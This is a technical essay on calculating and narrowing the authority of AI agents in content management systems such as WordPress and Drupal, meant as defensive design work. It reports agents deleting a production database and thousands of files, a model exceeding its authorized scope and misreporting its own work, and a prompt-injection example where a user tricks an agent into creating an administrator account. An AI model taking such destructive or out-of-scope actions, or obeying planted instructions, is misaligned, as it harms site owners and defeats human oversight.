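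Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, so his account isn't neutral. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes him as saying that Cursor's built-in prompt and his own project rules "failed simultaneously". The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the rule arguably didn't apply. Anyone who relies on written rules has to foresee the harmful action and hope that the agent complies. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion whether the rule didn't apply or the agent ignored it.

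Nobody can intervene in nine seconds. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026), a TechRadar report, describes another case, in which an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. The link-fixing agent could spoil all 40 articles before the administrator had opened the second one. She could make it ask permission before every change, but people get used to saying yes. In their paper on elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were no doubt reasonable, but the figure doesn't suggest that users read them closely.

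### The case for using the administrator's login anyway

There are good reasons to leave the permission system as it is, and some of them have only partial answers.

**The administrator is already accountable.** She chose the agent, connected it and gave it the task, so her employer can hold her responsible, as if she had run a faulty script. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported that internet users sided against Crane, the founder in the PocketOS case, when he blamed his agent, and it's fair to expect a founder to know where his backups are.

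But accountability determines who answers for the damage and doesn't limit how much damage the agent can do. It also works badly when the user has no chance to notice what is happening. The administrator who asked for a description of a picture didn't decide to promote anyone. If she had chosen what the agent could do, she could fairly be held accountable for that choice. Giving the agent less authority therefore still leaves her accountable for something definite, so I don't think this objection holds.

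Developers have relied on role checks for years, and new code for agents has no such record. That is a reason to keep the checks underneath any new limit, but they can't replace it because they only establish what the administrator may do. In the picture example, the checks worked perfectly and more testing would have found no fault in them, yet the agent still did something the administrator hadn't asked for.

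A second permission system can add errors. Some WordPress plugins restrict agents, and one of them published articles when an agent had asked to save drafts. Drupal warns that a developer who forgets to set the permission on a deletion tool may let an agent delete far more than intended.

If the new check can only refuse requests, and the old check on the user still runs, a mistake in the new check can't give the agent more access than the administrator's login would have. But the new check can block legitimate work by mistake, and a frustrated user may respond by granting the agent everything. An administrator who believes her agent is confined may also stop looking at what it does.

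Human administrators also make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong article or falling for fraudulent emails, but nobody proposes limiting them to 40 articles. Neither the prompt-injection tests nor the tool-selection studies compared agents with human administrators, so they don't show that agents make more mistakes per action.

Other differences between agents and people justify a limit. An agent can repeat a mistake across a whole site within seconds, and one instruction planted in a page can mislead every agent that reads it. A person would also grow suspicious long before the two-hundredth comment. Setting permissions task by task takes too much staff time to be practical for people, but that is less of an obstacle with agents. These are reasons to limit agents first, but they don't prove that agents are the worse risk.

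**Models are improving.** This is the hardest objection to answer. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Claude Opus 5's results on prompt injection also suggest improvement. If this continues, a separate permission system for agents may eventually seem not worth the expense.

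The next version of Astra, GPT-6.1, regressed, and OpenAI scrapped its release. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

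In *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and having it persist when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in persistence. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

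OpenAI found the problem in testing before it released the model to the public, which is some reason to trust developers. But a website's owner has no comparable protection, because WordPress accepts an application password from any program that presents it, whichever model it uses, and a user can switch to a weaker model without telling anyone.

Perfect scores also don't rule out occasional failures. Even if the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a model that failed 2% of the time would have about a 7% chance of passing them all. Real attackers also keep using the attacks that work rather than choosing at random.

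If models become reliable enough at ignoring planted instructions, the argument from prompt injection will be much weaker. Even then, an agent could misread a request such as "fix the broken links", and the administrator's login would let it act on the misreading anywhere on the site.

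## How is the agent's authority calculated from the user's?

An agent should be able to use a permission only if its user has that permission, the agent's own profile includes it, and somebody has granted it for the current task. Whatever passes all three tests is the agent's effective authority. In set notation, where ∩ stands for the members that sets have in common, the rule is:

effective authority = user ceiling ∩ agent profile ∩ grant

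The agent can never have a permission that the user lacks. The agent profile lists every permission the agent may ever use, whoever it works for. The people who run the site would normally write it once. The grant lists the permissions for one task and expires when that task ends. A grant can also limit which articles the agent may change and how, but permissions alone are enough to show the calculation.

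### Why the result can only get smaller

The agent's permissions are the intersection of the user ceiling, the profile and the grant. It can have `delete_users`, for example, only if all three include it. So neither a careless grant nor a generous profile can give the agent a permission its user lacks.

Removing a permission from any one list also removes it from the result. If `delete_users` is missing from the profile, it can't be in the intersection of the three sets, whatever the user ceiling and the grant contain. An administrator who sees an agent misbehaving can remove the permission from whichever list she can reach fastest. This works only if the CMS uses the current lists for every request. If it copied the result into a token in the morning, a change at noon might have no effect until the token expired.

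Widening the agent's authority takes more effort, because somebody has to make sure that all three lists contain the new permission.

### The 40 articles, with numbers

This example uses ten of the administrator's 52 permissions. Suppose the site has an editorial agent whose profile contains six of the ten, and the administrator grants it four of them to fix the broken links. An author on the site later gives the agent the same grant.

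| Permission | Administrator | Author | Agent profile | Grant | Agent working for the administrator | Agent working for the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `edit_posts` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `edit_published_posts` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `edit_others_posts` | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| `publish_posts` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
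| `upload_files` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| `delete_others_posts` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| `delete_users` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| `install_plugins` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| `manage_options` | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

For the administrator, the profile cuts ten permissions to six, and the grant cuts those to four. The grant removes publishing and uploading, which the agent doesn't need to fix links. They are in the profile because the agent helps with new articles on other days.

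The author's agent gets three permissions. His grant includes `edit_others_posts`, but he doesn't have that permission himself, so the agent doesn't get it. If he wrote six of the 40 articles, the agent can repair those six, and WordPress refuses its edits to the other 34. This works without a special profile for authors. A good interface would warn him about the 34 articles when he makes the grant, so that he doesn't find out from a list of errors.

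The profile made no difference to either final result, because the grant included only permissions the profile already allowed. The profile matters when a grant is too broad. If the administrator had clicked "approve" on a request for all ten permissions, the profile would still have limited the agent to six, and the agent couldn't have deleted an account.

The calculation compares the names of permissions, not what an agent could do with them. If a profile let the agent install and activate plugins, leaving out other permissions would be nearly pointless, because a plugin's code can change users and settings even when the agent lacks permission to change either.

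### When two lists are not enough

Many designs use only two of the three lists, the user's and the agent's. Red Hat, a business software company, built a demonstration in which agents summarise and review documents for a user. A policy engine, separate from the agents, works out which departments' documents the user and the agent may both read. In the main example, Bob may read Finance and Admin documents, and the summarizer-tech agent may read Finance and Engineering documents, so the agent may read only Finance documents for Bob.

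| Document | Bob himself | Bob through summarizer-tech |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering Roadmap | No | No |
| Q4 Financial Report | Yes | Yes |
| Admin Policies | Yes | No |
| HR Guidelines | No | No |
| All-Hands Summary (public) | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Bob has access to the Admin document, but the agent can't open it for him because the agent has no Admin access. It also can't open the Engineering document for him because he isn't in Engineering, although it could for a colleague who is.

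Bob's case is a favourable one. The demonstration has three users and four agents, which makes 12 possible pairs. Applying the rule to each of them gives these departments:

| | summarizer-hr (HR) | summarizer-tech (Finance, Engineering) | reviewer-ops (Engineering, Admin) | reviewer-general (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (Engineering, Finance) | None | Engineering, Finance | Engineering | Engineering, Finance |
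| Bob (Finance, Admin) | None | Finance | Admin | Finance, Admin |
| Carol (HR) | HR | None | None | HR |

In five of the 12 pairs, the calculation runs correctly but removes nothing, so the agent gets every department its user has. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) uses one of these pairs, Alice and summarizer-tech, to show how an agent gets temporary access to files stored with Amazon. Even if Alice only wants a summary of one financial report, the agent can also read every other Finance and Engineering file in the store.

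If a website administrator with 52 permissions connects an agent whose profile also has 52, the agent gets all 52. A profile modelled on the editor role would still give it 26. Only a grant reflects the job the agent is doing now. A profile has to cover every job the agent may ever do, so a more useful agent needs a broader profile.

Several designs add this third list. HashiCorp's *Secure agent permissions with Vault* describes a test version of Vault, a product that stores passwords and keys for other programs. In its example, a developer can read and change both her team's code-repository credentials and its production secrets. The agent's ceiling allows it only to read the repository credentials, and the token for one session names the single credential the agent needs.

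If the token has no list for the session, however, Vault skips that test and gives the agent everything that both Danielle's permissions and the agent's ceiling allow. A list with a misspelled type grants nothing. A CMS would do better to treat a missing list as an empty one, so that an agent without a list can do nothing.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) also calculates an agent's access from three conditions. A user who may open the document must have delegated authority to the agent, the agent must be working in a session where that access is allowed, and the delegation must cover the document. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's paper for the internet company Cloudflare, combines the user's and the agent's authority with a template for the task. The agreement between these designs gives some support to the third list, but none of the papers measures how many harmful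 actions the list stops.

### Drupal's "least permissive combination"

marcus_johansson's request to Drupal's developers proposes a two-list version of the rule, the "least permissive combination". If someone asks a chatbot to create an article, both that person and the agent need permission to create articles.

An agent's permissions could be stored by giving each agent a user account. Drupal's modules (plugins) and recipes (ready-made site configurations) would then have to create an account for every agent they supply. Somebody could also take over such an account or guess its password. marcus_johansson doesn't want to make agents seem more human than necessary, either.

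A role would avoid the login, but each module or recipe would add its own, so the site's list of roles would grow. A plain list of permissions would avoid both problems, but Drupal's developers would have to rebuild a complicated settings screen. He describes these objections as initial thoughts.

Any of these options would work, since the calculation needs only a set of permissions. With a role, however, there is a risk that somebody will assign it to the user instead of the agent. CMSs add roles together. In WordPress, for example, a user has all the permissions from her roles plus any granted to her directly, as WP Kama's *Roles and Capabilities for WordPress Users* explains. An administrator who also received an "agent" role with four permissions would still have all 52, and an author who received it would gain the right to edit his colleagues' articles. The CMS has to attach the role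 to the agent and compare it with the user's permissions.

marcus_johansson proposes that Drupal create a temporary user for each run, with only the permissions that the person and the agent share. Every existing permission check would then work without changes. But some Drupal permissions, such as "edit own article content", depend on who wrote the article, and a temporary user hasn't written anything. An author's agent might lose access to the author's work unless the developers handle this case separately.

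The work is unfinished. In November 2025, the Drupal AI Initiative, which coordinates Drupal's AI development, added *AI Agent User Permissions* (2025) to its list of planned results. According to the entry, all agents "now require" a role, and both the agent and its user need permission for a tool. Despite that wording, the entry was still marked as active in April 2026, and its details consisted of the word "TODO". Roles appear to be the favoured option, but the entry records no decision, and the original request was still waiting for one in late June 2026.

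Even a finished version would depend on each tool checking permissions. Drupal (2026) published a security advisory for its AI Agents module because a tool didn't sufficiently check permissions when it loaded content. A tool with this flaw would bypass the temporary user's limits just as it bypassed the real user's.

### Runs with no user present

The administrator may want the agent to check for broken links at two every morning. Nobody is logged in at that hour, so the CMS has no obvious user whose permissions can set the agent's upper limit.

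Under Drupal's proposal, the agent's own permissions would decide what it may do. In *Let an agent use a role when running a tool*, marcus_johansson had earlier suggested letting whoever sets up an agent raise its permissions for runs like the nightly job. Code for this existed, but the form was hidden and the trials had failed. Either approach would let the agent complete the nightly job, but without a ceiling, the agent isn't limited to what any particular person may do. A contributor who can't edit published articles could plant an instruction in a draft, and the agent would act on it with all its own permissions.

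In Drupal's code, a scheduled agent run is also hard to tell apart from an anonymous visitor's use of a public chatbot, so marcus_johansson suggests marking scheduled runs explicitly. If Drupal treated a visitor's request as a scheduled run, the request could run with all of the agent's permissions instead of the visitor's.

Red Hat's demonstration refuses any agent request that has no user behind it. This is safe, but it rules out the nightly check altogether.

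A third approach is to use the permissions of the person who scheduled the job. Microsoft does this in a preview feature of Business Central, its accounting and sales software. An agent can change customer records only if both it and the person who scheduled the task have permission to do so. Silverlock's example of a nightly finance job also starts from the authority of whoever initiated it.

In Business Central, an agent can exceed the permissions of the person who created its task, because if it stops to ask for help, it continues with the permissions of whoever answers. For example, an employee with few permissions could schedule a task, and after a manager answered a routine question, the agent could do things the employee isn't allowed to do. Limiting the agent to permissions that both people have would prevent this, but the manager then couldn't lend the agent a permission that the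 employee lacked.

Other systems give unattended agents permissions of their own. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* separates work done for a user from autonomous work, and warns against letting an agent impersonate the user it works for. Microsoft makes a similar division in Entra, its service for managing company accounts. An agent that schedules meetings for Alice gets only access that Alice has, but one that works across the whole company needs an administrator to grant it permissions directly.

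For a website, it is better to limit a scheduled agent's authority to that of the user who scheduled it. If an administrator schedules a nightly agent and later becomes an editor, the agent loses her administrator rights at its next run, provided the CMS looks up her permissions each time. If she leaves and somebody deletes her account, the job stops. This is inconvenient, but it is a reasonable time for a colleague to decide whether to continue the job under his own name.

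### Subject and actor in a token

To apply the rule, the CMS has to know both whose ceiling to use and which agent's profile. The standard on token exchange, RFC 8693, provides a place for each name. It describes how to record them in a JSON Web Token, a signed set of statements called claims. A token for the link-fixing agent might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "administrator",
  "act": { "sub": "link-fixer" },
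  "scope": "edit-articles"
}
```

The token's outer `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The `act` (actor) claim identifies the agent making the request, and `scope` limits what the token can be used for. An application password has no equivalent of the `act` claim.

Jones and colleagues also define a claim called `may_act`, which names a party allowed to act for the subject. If the administrator's token named the link-fixing agent there, the server that issues tokens could refuse a different agent that tried to act for her. Claims inside `act` only describe the actor, so a claim such as an expiry time belongs at the top level, where it applies to the whole token.

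These claims record who is involved, but somebody still has to calculate the agent's permissions. A token that names both the user and the agent but doesn't limit scope could let the agent do everything the user is allowed to do.

### Agents that call other agents

When an agent hands part of its work to another agent, the second agent may have access that the first didn't. Suppose Bob uses summarizer-tech, which limits access to Finance documents, and summarizer-tech then asks reviewer-general, which can read every department, for a second opinion. If the document service allows whatever both Bob and reviewer-general can read, the result is Finance and Admin, so reviewer-general can open the Admin document that summarizer-tech couldn't. If the service also requires that summarizer-tech have access, the result is still Finance.

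Red Hat limits the agent to the permissions that everyone in the delegation chain has. This is the right result, but the way Red Hat's tokens produce it conflicts with RFC 8693, which Red Hat cites as its pattern.

In the standard, the user stays in the outer `sub` throughout. The outermost `act` identifies the agent making the current request, and earlier agents are nested inside it. Jones and colleagues require a system that receives the token to base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Red Hat puts the current agent in `sub` and works backwards, so the user ends up in the innermost position. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) repeats this layout. For Bob's chain, the two arrangements would be:

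| Position in the token | RFC 8693 | Red Hat's layout |
|---|---|---|
| Outer `sub` | Bob | reviewer-general |
| `act` | reviewer-general | summarizer-tech |
| `act` inside `act` | summarizer-tech | Bob |

The demonstration's own document service expects Red Hat's layout, so the reversal causes no error there. But Red Hat also writes that any service able to validate these tokens can take part in the chain. A service that followed the standard would treat reviewer-general as the subject and summarizer-tech as the current actor. It would have to ignore Bob, so his permissions would no longer limit the agents' access. The two agents share access to Finance and Engineering, so the service could release the Engineering document, which Bob may not read.

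Following the standard's layout isn't enough to solve the original problem, because a service that checks only Bob and reviewer-general would return the Admin document. The permissions have to be narrowed earlier, when an agent exchanges its token for the next one. The server that issues the new token can intersect the permissions and write the result into the top-level `scope`. The document service then needs only the claims the standard allows it to use. Slides from PyTorch Conference Europe (2026) describe such a design, in which each exchange can narrow the scope but never expand it.

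Proving that the chain in a token is genuine remains difficult. RFC 8693 doesn't define how to preserve and validate the chain over several exchanges. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to do this, but it is still a draft.

A CMS can also avoid long chains of delegation by limiting their depth. Ibrahim and Li include a depth limit among their types of delegation. A limit of zero forbids the agent from passing its authority on, and a limit of one allows a single further agent. Zero would be enough for fixing 40 broken links, since the agent can do that without helpers. Where helpers are useful, the agent can give each one only part of its own authority. *Delegation as Data* (2026) demonstrates this with delegations that are stored as records and checked against a fixed set of policies, so adding a helper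 doesn't require new rules.

### One agent for several users

Many teams would rather share one agent than run a separate one for each member. Suppose an editorial team has an agent in its group chat. The administrator asks it to summarise an unpublished article about redundancies at the company. Later, a contributor who can't open that article asks the agent what is coming up this week.

If the CMS calculates the agent's authority separately for each request, the agent can't open the article for the contributor. But it can still answer from the summary already in the conversation, and because that doesn't require a tool call, the CMS doesn't check permissions.

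Silverlock illustrates the same problem using the example of Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. He considers it unsolved and knows of no widely used system that handles it from start to finish. Relying on an agent's discretion is not a good substitute, since agents violated privacy rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases in CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work that he cites.

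The agent could use only the permissions that everyone in the chat shares. That is safe, but a single contributor in the group would limit the agent to a contributor's rights, and it could no longer help the administrator with published content. The team could instead give each person a separate conversation with separate memory. Silverlock describes both as workable fallbacks but acknowledges that they make a shared agent less useful.

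He also suggests labelling every item the agent retrieves with the permissions that applied to it, then comparing those labels with the rights of whoever asks next. But the model mixes many items into one answer and does not reliably keep the labels attached.

Umbraco, another CMS, lets a site change an agent's tools for particular groups of users, so contributors and administrators can have different ones. This helps with requests that need a tool, but it doesn't by itself deal with what the agent already remembers. Until someone solves that problem, separate conversations are the safer choice for a website with unpublished material.

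### Accounts that pass every check

So far the user ceiling has been a list of permissions, but some accounts aren't limited by a list. On a network of WordPress sites, known as multisite, a super administrator passes every ordinary permission check. The developer SergeyBiryukov points out in WordPress's public tracker that this includes a check for `create_unicorns`, a permission that doesn't exist.

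Drupal has a similar account, user 1, which is the first account on a site. One of Drupal's automated tests confirms that user 1 holds a permission named "non-existent permission".

A super administrator has every permission, but intersecting those permissions with the profile and the grant still leaves a small set. The problem is how a CMS is likely to implement this. An obvious method is to take the user's permissions, mark those outside the grant as forbidden, and let WordPress run its usual check. But WordPress approves a super administrator's request before it looks at those marks. The agent then has authority over the whole network even though the site's settings show a grant of four permissions.

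The exception for super administrators is easy to miss, and finnj asked WordPress to document it in *current_user_can always returns true for Super Admins (Doc update)* after being caught out by it. According to a comment in the code, a super administrator has every permission "unless specifically denied", but an answer on WordPress Stack Exchange explains that setting a permission to false doesn't count as a denial. A developer has to use an earlier filter, `map_meta_cap`, to return `do_not_allow`. This may be why the Mandate plugin doesn't support super administrators.

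A CMS can avoid this problem by checking separately whether the profile includes the permission, whether the grant includes it, and whether the user may do it. A super administrator automatically passes the last check, but that can't override a failure in either of the others. However, a super administrator's own permissions don't limit the agent, so if the profile and the grant both wrongly include a permission, nothing else stops the agent from using it. Testing under such an account is also misleading. If a developer misspells a permission in a tool's check, the tool refuses ordinary users but works for the super administrator who tests it.

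Since version 10.3.0, a Drupal site can remove the exception by setting `security.enable_super_user` to false, which makes user 1 an ordinary account. Drupal advises this for any site where at least one user has the Administrator role. A site owner who gets locked out can change the setting back.

On a WordPress network, the simplest protection is to refuse agents that connect through a super administrator's account and have the administrator use an ordinary account for editorial work. Microsoft applies a comparable rule in Entra, where nobody can give an agent the Global Administrator role, and even an administrator can't approve certain powerful permissions for one. Microsoft says agents can have only less privileged roles, such as a reader's, but its list of permitted roles includes Exchange Administrator and SharePoint Administrator. The profile and the grant therefore still need to exclude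 many powers, even when agents can't use the most powerful accounts.

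## What should a grant name?

The administrator's four permissions for fixing links amount to "may edit articles". An agent with those permissions could replace the text of any published article with a single sentence and pass every permission check. To limit the agent to this job, her grant has to specify which articles it may change and what changes it may make.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, find the same weakness in OAuth scopes. A scope such as `files.read` doesn't record what the task is, which documents it concerns or how many calls it should take. They define least privilege for agents at five levels:

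- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool it has chosen
- which arguments it may give that tool
- how much data the tool returns to the model
- what the agent may pass on to another agent.

Their paper reviews other people's research and doesn't test the five levels, but they make a useful checklist for writing a grant.

### Five levels for 40 articles

Many CMSs offer an "update article" tool that replaces an article's whole text. To let an agent change only link addresses with this tool, the CMS would have to compare the old and new text on every call. It's easier to give the agent a tool that replaces a specified address in an article with a new one, so that the agent never submits article text. The agent also needs tools to list an article's links and test whether an address works. Surapani and colleagues warn that hiding the other tools isn't enough, because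 it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the ones it still sees.

An agent doesn't always need every tool it is permitted to use. It has no reason to replace a link until it has found that the link is broken, so the CMS can require that result before accepting a replacement. The CMS can also limit the number of calls. If most of the articles have one or two broken links, a limit of 100 replacements should be plenty, and an agent that reaches it has probably misunderstood something.

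For arguments, Surapani and colleagues give the example of an email tool that distinguishes saving a draft from sending it, and recipients the user approved from those the agent inferred. The link-fixing agent's riskiest argument is the new address, because the agent infers it. The CMS can require the address to begin with `https`, which rules out addresses that contain program code. It can also accept new addresses on the broken link's own domain and hold all others for the administrator. The domain check can fail if the domain has lapsed and has a new owner, and a call that passes every check can still link to the wrong page.

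The agent should get back only the data it needs. EmDash's tool for fetching an item returns all of its fields and has no setting for requesting fewer. To fix links, the agent needs the addresses and the sentence around each one, but not the editors' private notes. The tool that tests addresses can return only a page's title and whether it loads, which gives strangers less text in which to plant instructions. But the agent then can't read a page to confirm that it covers the right subject, so it will leave more links for the administrator.

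Since this job needs no helpers, the grant lets the agent pass nothing on.

Here is the finished grant in plain words. The field names are made up, and a stored version would need exact dates and article numbers.

```
{
  "user": "administrator",
  "agent": "link-fixer",
  "task": "Fix broken links in 40 published articles",
  "expires": "today at 17:00",
  "articles": "101 to 140",
  "tools": {
    "list-links": {
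      "returns": "addresses and the sentence around each"
    },
    "check-address": {
      "address": "on a domain these articles already link to",
      "returns": "whether the page loads, and its title"
    },
    "replace-link": {
      "old address": "in the article, and broken when checked",
      "new address": "https, same domain, and working when checked",
      "other domains": "ask the administrator",
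      "limit": "100 calls"
    }
  },
  "other agents": "none",
  "anything else": "deny"
}
```

The last line matters most, because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended denying access by default in 1975. If the administrator leaves out something the agent needs, the agent gets an error and she can correct the grant. If she had instead listed what to forbid, she might not notice an omission until the agent had done damage.

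Some products start from the opposite default. *Enable Abilities for MCP*, a WordPress plugin, turns on all its abilities when a site first activates it, and the administrator has to turn off the ones she doesn't want.

With this grant, the CMS would decide some typical calls as follows:

| What the agent tries to do | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a broken link in article 112 with a working address on the same domain | Allow | It meets every condition |
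| Replace a broken link in article 141 | Refuse | The grant covers articles 101 to 140 |
| Replace a working link in article 112 | Refuse | The check didn't find it broken |
| Point a broken link at a different domain | Ask the administrator | The agent inferred the domain |
| Delete a spam comment under article 112 | Refuse | The grant has no tool for comments |
| Replace a broken link at 17:01 | Refuse | The grant has expired |

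The administrator might have been glad to lose the spam comment, but she didn't ask the agent to delete it.

### One tool name for many operations

A grant that lists tools by name works only if each name stands for one operation. This isn't true of the WordPress MCP Adapter's default server, where one of the three tools, `mcp-adapter-execute-ability`, runs whichever ability the agent names, provided the site has exposed that ability to agents.

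According to *Default MCP Server*, WordPress' guide to the adapter, the developers chose three general tools so that the tool list stays short however many abilities a site has. An AI application normally loads a description of every tool before it starts work. Hundreds of descriptions take up much of the text a model can consider at once and make it harder for the model to choose the right tool. A proposal to Drupal's developers for a similar set of three puts the practical limit for MCP at around 40 tools.

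The general tool makes approval by name almost meaningless. Suppose a site exposes the following abilities, the last two of them invented for this example:

| Tool the user approves | Ability named in the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `mcp-adapter-execute-ability` | `core/get-site-info` | Reads information about the site |
| `mcp-adapter-execute-ability` | `example/replace-link` | Changes one link |
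| `mcp-adapter-execute-ability` | `example/delete-user` | Deletes an account |

If the administrator approves the tool so that the agent can read the site's name, and her AI application remembers approvals by tool name, that approval also lets the agent use the same tool to delete an account. WordPress still runs the ability's permission check, but she passes it because she is an administrator.

MCP servers can attach hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. WordPress can't give a precise hint for the general tool, so its guide describes it as a tool that "may modify data depending on executed ability". An application that relied on this hint would have to assume that any call might change data.

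The approval also grows over time. If the administrator approves the general tool on Monday and installs a plugin on Wednesday, her approval extends to every ability the plugin exposes. This happens because plugins can add abilities without anyone reconfiguring the server, which the guide presents as an advantage.

One solution is for a developer to build a custom server and list its abilities by name. Each ability becomes a separate tool with its own description. The server in the WordPress Developer Blog's tutorial has a single ability, which lists the addresses of a site's pages. A server for the link-fixing agent would have three abilities.

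Sharma (2026), in *Official WordPress MCP Adapter Review (2026)*, compares default and custom servers. An agent needs three calls to find and use an ability on the default server and only one on a custom server. However, a custom server's list of tools grows with every ability. Sharma recommends a custom server for a small, fixed set of tools. Her employer, InstaWP, sells a competing product, but the comparison draws on the adapter's own documentation.

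The default server keeps running alongside a custom one unless a developer turns it off with one line of code, using the filter `mcp_adapter_create_default_server`. An administrator who sets up a narrow server and forgets this step leaves the general tool available at another address.

The other solution is to keep the general tool and have the grant check which ability the agent names. *MCP Abilities Guard*, another WordPress plugin, lets an administrator set each ability to run, wait for approval or never run. She could allow `example/replace-link` and reject `example/delete-user`, even though the agent calls both through the same tool.

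A grant should name individual abilities rather than whole plugins. Pollora's connector for WordPress, which republishes abilities from other plugins, works from a selection of individual abilities. Its documentation gives the example of Meta Box, a single plugin that can both read a field's value and delete a whole group of fields.

A plugin update can also change what a tool does under the same name. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend tying an approval to the tool's version and a digital fingerprint of its description, and rechecking the approval whenever either changes.

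### Fixed values in Drupal

Drupal has a similar problem with general tools. It calls each item it stores an entity, whether the item is an article, a comment or a user account, and a general "Create Entity" tool can make any of them.

In an example from Drupal's documentation, a site has a button that turns a user's sentence into a comment. The agent behind the button has the Create Entity tool. A malicious user asks the agent to create an account named "Hacked" with the administrator role and the password 1234. The agent creates the account, and the malicious user can then take over the site.

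This user had permission to create comments but presumably not accounts. The attack therefore works only if the tool doesn't properly check his permissions or runs with more permissions than he has. A proper check would stop him, but it wouldn't help if an administrator's agent read the same request in somebody else's text, as in the profile picture example.

Property Restrictions, which Drupal introduced in version 1.1.0 of its AI module, close this gap by limiting the values a tool accepts. If the site's developer restricts `entity_type` to comments, the tool can't create an account, no matter who is using the agent or what the agent has read. If an agent needs to create accounts, the developer can restrict `role` so that it can't create administrator accounts.

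These restrictions work only if somebody sets them. Drupal's developers assume in their documentation that many people won't read about them, so they planned "base tools" for version 1.2.0, which stay unavailable until somebody configures them. This is safer, since a developer who skips the configuration gets a tool that doesn't work instead of one that can create administrators.

Restricting `entity_type` to articles would still leave every article open to changes by the link-fixing agent. A suitable tool would also need fixed values for the 40 article numbers and for the part of each article the agent may change.

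### Permissions that lead to more permissions

Some permissions let whoever holds them gain others. In WordPress they include the following:

| Permission | How its holder can gain more |
|---|---|
| `create_users` with `promote_users` | Create an administrator's account and log in to it |
| `edit_users` | Change an administrator's password and log in as her |
| `install_plugins` with `activate_plugins` | Add program code that can change anything on the site |
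| `manage_options` | Raise the role that new accounts receive, and open registration to the public |
| `unfiltered_html` | Put a script in an article that uses the rights of any administrator who opens the page |

A tool that edits roles belongs in the same group, since it can add a permission to a role that somebody already has.

Mark Miller and his colleagues, who study capabilities in Hardy's sense, use "permission" for what a program may do directly and "authority" for everything it can bring about, including through other programs and people. In their terms, the "effective authority" calculated from the user ceiling, agent profile and grant is a set of permissions. To find out what the agent can bring about, the administrator also has to ask what each permission leads to.

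A short list can therefore be much more dangerous than a long one. Compare two grants:

| | Grant A | Grant B |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | `read`, `edit_posts`, `edit_published_posts`, `edit_others_posts` | `read`, `install_plugins`, `activate_plugins` |
| Number | 4 | 3 |
| What the agent may do directly | Edit articles | Add plugins and switch them on |
| What it can bring about | Changes to articles | Anything a plugin's code can do, including deleting accounts and articles |

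Grant B has fewer permissions, and none of them mentions articles or users, yet it gives the agent control of the whole site.

The grant and the agent profile can't contain this damage either. They limit only the agent's requests, and a new plugin or administrator account acts on its own. The new account still works after the grant expires, and revoking the agent's password doesn't remove it.

Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. *Agent Abilities for MCP* leaves out abilities that change roles or run code, and it gives any user an agent creates through its own abilities the site's default role. This limit is sensible, but if another plugin's ability can change the default role, an agent with both abilities could raise that role and then create a user. Administrators can add abilities from other plugins, so they need to check such combinations themselves.

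Labels such as "read" and "write" don't identify the permissions that could let an agent take over a site. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for MCP tools, classifies `wordpress_add_capability` as a "medium risk" write tool and recommends a rate limit, such as 10 calls a minute. Judging by its name, the tool gives a user or role another permission. A rate limit helps against an agent that changes hundreds of articles by mistake, but one call to this tool could be enough to take over a site.

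The simplest precaution is to leave all such permissions out of the agent profile. If an agent has to do a job that normally requires one, a developer can write a tool that does only that job. For example, a magazine that often hires freelancers could have a tool that creates contributors' accounts and has no input for the role. The tool's code would still use WordPress's power to create users, but the agent couldn't use the tool to make an administrator.

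If the grant leaves out `unfiltered_html`, WordPress removes scripts and some embedded content from any article the agent saves. An agent fixing a link in one of the 40 articles could therefore also remove a booking form that the administrator had embedded there. The link-replacing tool should check for such content before saving and leave any article that contains it to her.

Permissions that seem harmless can have unexpected effects, depending on what else the site runs. If a plugin posts every updated article to social media, an agent that fixes links in 40 articles may also trigger 40 posts. This wouldn't appear in the grant, so the administrator has to know which of the site's plugins react to an edit.

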